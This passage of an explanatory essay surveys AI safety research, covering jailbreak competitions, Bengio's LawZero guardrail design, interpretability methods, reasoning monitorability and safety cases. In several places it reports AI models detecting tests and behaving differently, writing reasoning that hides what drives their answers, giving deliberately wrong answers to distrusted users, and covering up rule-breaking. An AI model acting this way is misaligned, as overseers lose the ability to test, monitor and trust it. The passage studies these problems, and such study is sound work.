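Also in 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a large public competition to break the safeguards of 19 AI models already in commercial use. Competitors found more than 60,000 successful attacks. With that many successes, more than a few rare tricks must work, but the failure rate also depends on how many attempts people made. Companies have since made their safeguards much harder to break, though skilled attackers still get through. The competition deserves only part of the credit, because companies had other reasons to improve their safeguards, including attacks by real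 criminals.

Outside researchers can test a company's models, but they have limited influence over what the company does with the results. When the external evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model so often said it seemed to be in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. To its credit, Anthropic published this conclusion in its safety report on the model. But it also released the model, and Apollo could not make it wait for a better test.

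### Building an alternative: LawZero

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, wants to replace part of the process for making AI. In its launch statement, he says that current frontier systems already show signs of deception and self-preservation. He blames the way companies train them. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, and one that learns from people's ratings may learn to please them rather than tell the truth.

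80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, explains how his proposed "Scientist AI" would work:

1. Engineers take mostly the same text that companies use today, but label it. Most of it counts as communication, meaning only that someone said something. A smaller part counts as fact, such as mathematical proofs, the output of computer programs and scientific measurements.
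2. They train the model to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and to explain why people said what they said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.
3. A user asks about a claim in ordinary language. The model gives a probability, and an indication of how far it trusts its own estimate.
4. The model then serves as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action will do harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.
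5. Later, engineers turn the same model into an agent by asking which action would probably achieve the user's goal while remaining safe.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compared the basic model to a weather forecasting model, which predicts rain without wanting it. The design would keep most of today's technology, including large neural networks and the usual methods of adjusting their weights. It would change the format of the data and what the model learns to predict.

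The guardrail's usefulness would depend heavily on the threshold its operators set for blocking an action. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 of the 100. It would also stop 9,999 harmless actions, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless actions but let more harmful ones through. Accurate probabilities would help the operators choose a sensible threshold, but they would still have to trade false alarms against missed harmful actions.

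#### From $30 million to C$300 million

LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". At the time, LawZero hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

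Canada and Germany announced their support for LawZero in September. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports funding of C$300 million (more than US$200 million) and plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. LawZero (2026) itself describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. Bengio persuaded two governments to fund an approach that the leading companies had largely ignored, and few outside researchers have managed anything comparable.

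#### Will it arrive in time, and will it work?

80,000 Hours cites unnamed critics who argue that the companies' models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, and Bengio thought a full-scale model would need billions. The government funding is much more than $35 million but still well short of what he thought was needed.

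A guardrail could be ready sooner than a complete rival to ChatGPT. LawZero is pursuing two kinds of experiment. In one, its researchers train small models from scratch by Bengio's method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, they retrain existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. Retraining is quicker and could soon show whether a model can become more honest without losing much capability, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees that are the main attraction of the idea. A small guardrail may also fail to foresee the consequences of a much more capable agent's actions.

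Critics also doubt that the method would be technically sound in practice. According to Bengio's proofs, if training meets certain conditions, the chance of the AI doing harm of its own accord becomes vanishingly small. He had not yet published them when he gave the interview. Even if the proofs are correct, engineers have to show that a real network, trained on finite and sometimes mislabelled data, comes close enough to meeting those conditions. The plan to use one model as both agent and guardrail is another worry, because a mistaken belief about the world could lead the model to propose a harmful action and then approve it.

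Bengio accepts that nothing is certain but argues that, with stakes this high, it would be foolish to rely only on patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund LawZero alongside other work, though it doesn't show that LawZero will succeed, and he doesn't claim that it does. He also acknowledges that his guarantees wouldn't stop people from misusing a safe model or removing its guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than an AI escaping control by accident.

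### Is it safety work or capabilities work?

Bengio believes Scientist AI might reason better than today's models, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that they are too busy keeping up with one another to try a different approach. If he is right about its reasoning, the companies would have a commercial reason to adopt a safer design, and also a new way to make AI more powerful.

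Much safety work carries some risk of helping companies build more capable AI, which researchers call capability spillover. For example, methods that help people supervise a system more capable than themselves might catch a dangerous mistake, but they might also give a company the confidence to build a system that nobody could otherwise supervise. An outside researcher who publishes such a method has no say in which happens.

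*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, with the same models' scores for general capability. Many safety scores rose closely with capability. A company could therefore improve them just by building a stronger model, and present ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety.

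In an invented example of such a comparison, five models are ranked from 1 to 5 by general capability. If a safety test ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no overall relationship. The test is probably measuring much the same thing as capability. If it ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.3, so the test is measuring something else.

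A property can be important even when the correlation is high. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it knows more. But companies already have strong reasons to make that improvement, so a safety researcher adds less by working on it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test full of random errors would also have a low correlation. A correlation across different models also can't show what caused the improvement, since the company with the most capable model may also have done the most safety training.

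The scientists who met in Singapore in 2026 used "safetywashing" more broadly, for any work that people justify as safety research but that brings no net benefit to safety. This definition is closer to what matters, but it is much harder to apply because the benefit depends on how others use the results. A researcher can at least check whether a method makes a model safer at the same level of capability, which is why LawZero's comparison of small models matched in size and data is a sensible design.

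### Why so few safety researchers study people

A more basic weakness of benchmarks is that their designers have to decide in advance what counts as harm. One technical researcher told Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output" (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). Social scientists are well placed to help with this because they can observe how AI affects its users.

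Outside researchers can sometimes study safety problems with few resources. In 2026 Dai and colleagues analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Forum users aren't typical of all users, so the posts couldn't show how common dependence was, but they gave an early warning, and analysing them required no help from OpenAI.

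Other questions need experiments. In an uplift study, for example, researchers ask some people to attempt a task with an AI system and others without it, to measure how much the system helps. The task might be a harmless stand-in for part of a cyberattack. The results can help people decide whether to release the system in ways that its score on a quiz can't.

Bo and colleagues wanted to know why research with human participants is rare in AI safety and ethics. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting them mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. In every discipline they compared, people valued such research more than they practised it. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8, and career worries only 0.93.

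One researcher said in an interview that they lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's figures for very different kinds of work, and a large computational experiment can cost far more. Still, the gap helps explain why one interviewee's colleague wanted to give up large human studies and go back to benchmarks. Recruiting participants can also be difficult. One team had to start again several times after fraudsters posed as qualified participants.

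Some obstacles come from colleagues. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, saw more advantage in human studies than technical researchers did. Several junior researchers said supervisors discouraged such work. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

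The sceptics' concerns about quality are reasonable, though. Interviewees from governance and the social sciences also complained of badly controlled experiments and studies that could not answer their research questions. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make weak work look more credible. Their sample probably leaves out many of the strongest sceptics, since people who volunteered for an interview were likely to favour research with human participants already, and few respondents worked in industry.

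For a social scientist, the most practical way to contribute may be to join a technical team before it decides what to measure. Funders can help by budgeting for the real cost of study participants, and universities can help by letting two supervisors from different fields share a student. Nonprofits and companies often have no ethics board to approve risky studies. One nonprofit manager therefore pays for student fellowships at universities, where the students have access to an ethics board and some independence from the companies whose products they study.

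## Can explainable AI make AI safer, and what work does it need?

Studies of people are especially useful for explainable AI, since an explanation is no help unless someone can use it. Researchers use the word "explanation" to mean an account of how much each part of the input contributed to the output, an account of which internal parts of the model computed the answer, or the reasoning the model wrote before answering. An explanation of one kind can be accurate and still reveal nothing about the other two.

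### Which inputs produced the score?

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 1. It gives an applicant 0.20 if it has no information about them, 0.50 if it has only their income, 0.30 if it has only their debt, and 0.80 if it has both. The bank wants to know how much of the 0.60 rise from 0.20 to 0.80 to attribute to income and how much to debt.

The difficulty is that the answer depends on which comes first. Income adds 0.30 on its own but 0.50 once the model already has the debt figure. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, solved an equivalent problem in 1953 when he worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. His solution is to average each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017, in a method called SHAP. The share of input i is:

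φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half:

Income: ½ × (0.50 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40

Debt: ½ × (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20

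The shares always add up to the total, here 0.60, which is much of the method's appeal. But they can hide how the inputs work together. Income alone adds 0.30 and debt alone adds 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and the formula gives half of it to each. An applicant who sees "income: 0.40" can't tell that a quarter of that depends on their debt.

These numbers also don't show what causes what. The 0.40 comes from comparing the score when the applicant's income is known with the score when it isn't, so it doesn't mean that a pay rise would add 0.40 to the score, or anything at all. It doesn't show that income makes people repay their loans either, since a steady job might lead to both the income and the repayment.

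Engineers also have to decide what "not having" an input means. Suppose another model ignores debt, and low debt always goes with high income among the bank's customers. One engineer fills in the missing income from customers with the same debt. Low debt alone then raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80, so debt and income get 0.30 each. Another engineer fills it in from all customers, and income gets the whole 0.60. Both results are Shapley values, but the second describes what the model computes, while the first also reflects the link between debt and income among the customers.

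Attribution methods can also fail outright. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the trained weights of image classifiers and found that some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of each picture, so the highlights can't have depended much on what the model had learned. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that explanation tools generate. The tools often ranked a harmless feature as the most important. A lender could use the same method to hide discrimination.

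Karimi (2026), in *Position*, blames the disagreements in this field on a lack of causal models, which describe how the rest of a system would respond if somebody changed one thing. The loan applicant's case involves two causal systems, the bank's model and the applicant's life. Engineers can experiment on the bank's model by lowering the debt figure and running it again. But if the applicant sells a car to pay off the debt and then can't get to work, their income falls as well, and rerunning the model would not have predicted that.

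Karimi also proves that the true causal model is enough to answer every question he considers, including why a decision came out as it did and what would have changed it. He defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, which makes the result less impressive. The proof also assumes no hidden common causes, which is rarely a safe assumption about borrowers. He accepts that finding the causal model is the hard part. Still, he is right that many people want causal answers from methods that can't supply them.

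### Which parts of the model computed it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to follow the computation inside a model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, that each produce a number. Early researchers found that some neurons in image models responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

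A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating these concepts. Researchers use it roughly like this:

1. They run the model on a great deal of text and record the activity of one layer, which gives a long list of numbers, x, for each word or part of a word.
2. They train a second network to describe each list using a large dictionary of "features", and to rebuild the list from that description. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where x̂ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.
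3. They, or another AI model, read the passages in which each feature is most active, and give it a label.
4. They turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. When the company's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features combine into circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin.

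Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features of this kind to investigate a safety problem in which a model gives wrong answers to people it has reason to distrust. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions), about what guessing would produce. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Features that detect harm interacted with features linked to refusal, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% (120 questions).

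That is better evidence about cause than a Shapley value, because the team changed something inside the model and the answers changed too. But suppressing refusal might restore the answers for more than one reason, so their explanation also depends on how well they traced the attention. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and it covers one small model from 2024 and a very artificial kind of question. Karimi considers mechanistic interpretability a real success in finding causes, but he points out that nobody can follow billions of parts. Someone has to group them into larger units that people can understand, without losing what matters.

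#### Are sparse autoencoders worth the trouble?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that they work well when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need ideas, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. One simpler method is to record a model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtract one recording from the other. Anthropic's researchers used this difference to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 stop treating its tests as tests. The model had previously scored 0% for misbehaviour, and the researchers realised this was because it recognised that it was being tested.

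Some researchers now doubt that the concepts are as tangled as they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes most of the change to better tools and better-designed models. Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his idea a working hypothesis. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and on which responses a researcher considers too weak to matter.

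Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using single neurons for safety work on open-weight models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, which fits with how easily others have trained it back in. If neurons are good enough, researchers with little computing power benefit most, because an open-weight model already includes its neurons, whereas someone has to spend computing power to train an autoencoder.

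### Can people just read the model's reasoning?

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is much easier than either method and requires no access to the weights. A company can have another model read all of this reasoning and raise an alarm if, for example, an agent writes that it will delete a log to cover up a mistake.

But a model's written reasoning can mislead. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers with planted patterns and other nudges. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task, and the models wrote plausible justifications that rarely mentioned the nudge. Written reasoning is more trustworthy on problems that a model can't solve without it, because the model has to use the steps it writes to reach the answer. But as models improve, they can solve more problems without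 writing the steps down.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December study from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check on frontier models. Two companies have seen signs of this in their own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

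Interpretability may supply a partial replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains two copies of the model together. One copy describes a list of the model's internal numbers in words, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried useful information about the numbers.

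Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research had distrusted its own results on that version because the model so often remarked on being tested. The method found further cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised a test but its written output did not mention it, so someone reading only the visible reasoning would have missed them. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain enough correct detail to rebuild the numbers along with some invented detail, so the team checked its case studies with other methods. Anyone who uses such descriptions as evidence in a safety case would need to do the same.

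### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if it persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their results, but explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

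The result was only slightly more encouraging for doctors and other clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, they diagnosed 73.0% of the cases correctly. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The images were supposed to help clinicians notice that something was wrong with the biased model, but they mostly failed to do so.

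Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result with 731 people solving mazes alongside a simulated AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. The difficulty of checking explanations probably accounts for some of the failures elsewhere. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze reaches the exit, but a clinician shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the patch matters.

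Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested several such designs, including one that asked people to decide for themselves first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations alone did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its explanations by customer satisfaction may therefore pick ones that do less to prevent over-reliance.

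### Does anyone use the explanations?

In *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real work. They say people often generate explanations and then discard them, because researchers keep inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for. In their example, a heat map of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

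To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined a goal for their explanations and 11% included a study with users. When the team checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. An error rate of 12% is large compared with a figure of 11%, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the errors would have to be far larger to hide regular testing on people across the field. The sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such tests are more common.

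They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that explanations rarely influence real work, which is based more on earlier studies. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point to evidence that people can be keen on explanations they have misunderstood. The survey does show that many people find explanations useful without having a good way to tell whether those explanations are right.

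One objection is that useful theory often comes after years of tinkering, as it did with neural networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that people building neural networks could always see whether the networks' predictions were improving, while explainability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. That is a good answer, and it makes designing such a measure one of the more valuable things a newcomer could do. They exempt research that aims only to understand how models work, so their criticism applies to mechanistic interpretability mainly when its results are meant to help someone do a job.

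#### Use a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of that paper, has long argued against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and that one that always agreed could replace the model.

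Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues found a model that is about as accurate and can be stated in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Anyone can see that this model uses age and sex, and can object to that.

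This is a strong case for loans, bail and other decisions based on a few meaningful facts. It is much weaker for a model that writes software, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is readable by design. Readable models don't guarantee good decisions either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, mostly on estimating apartment prices. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

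### Amodei's appeal, and what happened next

Amodei published his essay in April 2025 to recruit more people to interpretability. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably find faults such as a tendency to deceive. He thought it very likely that one would exist within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

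He encourages outsiders to join because the work resembles basic science, much of it doesn't need huge computing power, and the research on circuits had just opened many new directions. He especially encourages neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network far more easily than from a brain. As evidence that the methods were becoming useful, he describes an exercise in which one team secretly trained a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

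He wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes mandating these tests for now, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require. He also wants governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China. He argues that if democracies were one or two years ahead, they could use some of that lead to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems.

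Anthropic stands to gain from much of this. Export controls handicap its Chinese competitors, and Amodei says the company hopes to profit from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations. He also uses the essay to advertise jobs on the company's own team. None of that makes the research less useful, and he urges rival companies to invest in it too. The argument for export controls is weaker, because it works only if the country in front slows down, and he describes a race in which that would be very difficult.

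In December 2026, with the target date close, the researchers who would have to meet it have changed their priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. Lindsey writes that it has shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He mentions the decline of visible reasoning, and incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up breaking the rules. Finding out why they did so often requires knowing what was going on inside the model at the time. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. To explain why, he says that in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, the field's ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding were useless and a simple subtraction worked.

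So two of the leading teams have moved away from seeking the complete understanding suggested by Amodei's brain scan analogy, partly because narrower tools are already finding real faults, which he also wanted. But finding some faults is far from finding most of them, and nobody can calculate the proportion found without knowing the total. Teams can plant faults and count how many the auditors catch, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

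### What outsiders can contribute

Researchers who want to work on model internals could start with *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose many co-authors come from universities, nonprofits, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers can also build on existing tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) did much the same for an improved tool that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers, and added a demonstration that anyone can try in a web browser.

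Much of the remaining work needs people from outside machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an explanation method first specify what it is supposed to explain and to whom, and describe an experiment that could prove their claim wrong. Engineers can't easily do this alone for a hospital ward or a loan office.

| Background | Useful work | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
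| Computer science | Try to refute published explanations; compare new methods with simple ones | Open-weight models and modest computing power |
| Neuroscience | Adapt ways of studying brains to artificial networks | Open-weight models and a collaborator who knows them well |
| Statistics and economics | Work out which causal claims the data can support; group a model's parts into units that people can follow | Data on real decisions, or a model to experiment on |
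| Psychology and human-computer interaction | Measure whether explanations improve decisions or cause over-trust | Participants, and the time and money to recruit them |
| Philosophy and cognitive science | Define what counts as an explanation, or as a "concept" inside a model | Mostly time |
| Medicine, law and finance | Specify which decision an explanation should help with; try a readable model first | Access to people who make such decisions |

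The most useful projects may combine psychology with interpretability research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents were better at uncovering a fault planted in a model when given written descriptions of the model's internal activity. A psychologist and an interpretability researcher could give human auditors similar descriptions, some accurate and some subtly wrong, and measure how often the auditors spot the wrong ones.

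## What are engineers urged to do?

Most engineers who work with AI take a model that someone else made and build it into a hospital's booking system, a bank's loan process or a government website. They and the smaller number who train models settle many practical questions before a manager or regulator sees the system.

| Decision | Engineers who build models | Engineers who put models into products and services |
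|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept an opaque model | Reject a design that performs slightly better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read | Try a readable model first, and use an opaque one only if it does the job much better |
| What to test | How the model behaves in lifelike conditions, and whether it can get out of the test environment | How well it works on the organisation's own cases, including those of small groups |
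| What to log | Changes to training, failed tests and near misses | Each input and output, the model's version, and what staff did next |
| When a person must approve | Before the model gets internet access or new permissions | Before any step that is costly or hard to undo |
| When to refuse | When managers want to release a model despite a failed test | When nobody has the time or knowledge to check the output |

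Requiring human approval is easy, but making it useful is hard. An employee who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them by habit. If the engineer asks for approval only on the 20 riskiest, the employee has 24 minutes for each. Logging the model's version also matters, because suppliers update their models. Without that record, a hospital that notices worse results can't tell whether they come from a change in the model or in its patients.

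### How a safety case works

Engineers in safety-critical industries bring such decisions together in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted it.

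Suppose a hospital clinic receives 12,000 referral letters a year, 600 of them about patients who need an appointment within two weeks. Doctors currently sort the letters by hand. An engineer proposes an AI tool that ranks them by urgency, after which a nurse reads the low-ranked letters and moves up any that look urgent. In this invented example, the safety case has four parts:

- **Claim:** at this clinic, urgent patients are no more likely to wait too long with the tool than without it, whichever group they belong to.
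- **Argument:** the tool ranks most urgent patients highly, and the nurse catches most of those it misses.
- **Evidence:** the engineer ran the tool on last year's letters, for which the diagnoses are now known. In a trial, the nurse caught three-quarters of the tool's misses.
- **Defeaters**, meaning anything that would undermine the claim: a group of patients for whom the tool does much worse, a nurse who trusts the ranking too much, or a change in how family doctors write their letters.

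The engineer then looks for defeaters, and finds one among the 60 urgent patients whose doctors wrote very short letters.

| Method | Urgent patients who wait too long, of 600 | Of the 60 with short letters |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors sort by hand | 9 | 1 |
| Tool alone | 12 | 9 |
| Tool, then nurse | 3 | about 2 |
| Tool, then nurse, but doctors sort short letters by hand | about 2 | 1 |

Overall, the tool and the nurse together do much better than the doctors, with 3 misses instead of 9. But they may do worse for patients with short letters. The difference between one missed patient and two could be chance, but the engineer has to show that the tool is no worse for this group, and can't do that. The engineer can solve the problem by leaving the short letters to the doctors.

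The result also depends on the nurse reading each letter before seeing its rank. If seeing a low rank first led her to catch only a quarter of the tool's misses, the original design would miss 9 patients, as many as sorting by hand. If the hospital later cut the nurse's post to save money, the argument would no longer support the claim, and the engineer would have good reason to refuse to keep the tool running.

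### Have AI companies borrowed the name without the method?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that the published examples for frontier AI differ greatly from established practice. Their main complaint is that researchers writing about frontier AI mostly focus on release, when the developer argues that the finished model is safe because tests found no serious enough problems. In other industries, engineers start the safety case with the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step.

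They also find that some examples leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. One example uses test results as direct support for a claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. But a model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because the testers used it badly, or because it recognised the test and held back. The developer would need an argument that rules out the last two explanations.

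Feakins and colleagues want developers to start safety work before training, for instance by deciding whether to leave text about dangerous weapons out of the training data. Developers would keep a log of hazards, record what they did about each, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. This is sensible, but early decisions are weaker evidence of safety in AI than in aviation. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part changes the chance of a fracture, while an AI engineer often can't predict how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aircraft engineers do.

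Deciding how much remaining risk to accept is harder still. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk, and no model could pass. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further improvements would cost grossly more than they achieve. But an AI company would be judging what is reasonable while other people bore most of the risk.

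Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A British military accident supports such doubts. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

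AI makes it easier to repeat this mistake, because a model can write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that whoever approves a release should also have to show that they understand it. They would state this in writing and back it up by explaining the safety argument, predicting what the system will do, and challenging weak points. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The manager of the referral clinic, for example, might have to predict what would happen to patients with short letters while the nurse was on holiday.

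Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that working out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to improve the design. They haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish understanding from a rehearsed answer. They also point out that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier AI companies don't currently provide. The referral tool's engineer, for example, can measure how many patients the tool misses but knows little about how the model's maker trained it.

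### Robinson's proposal

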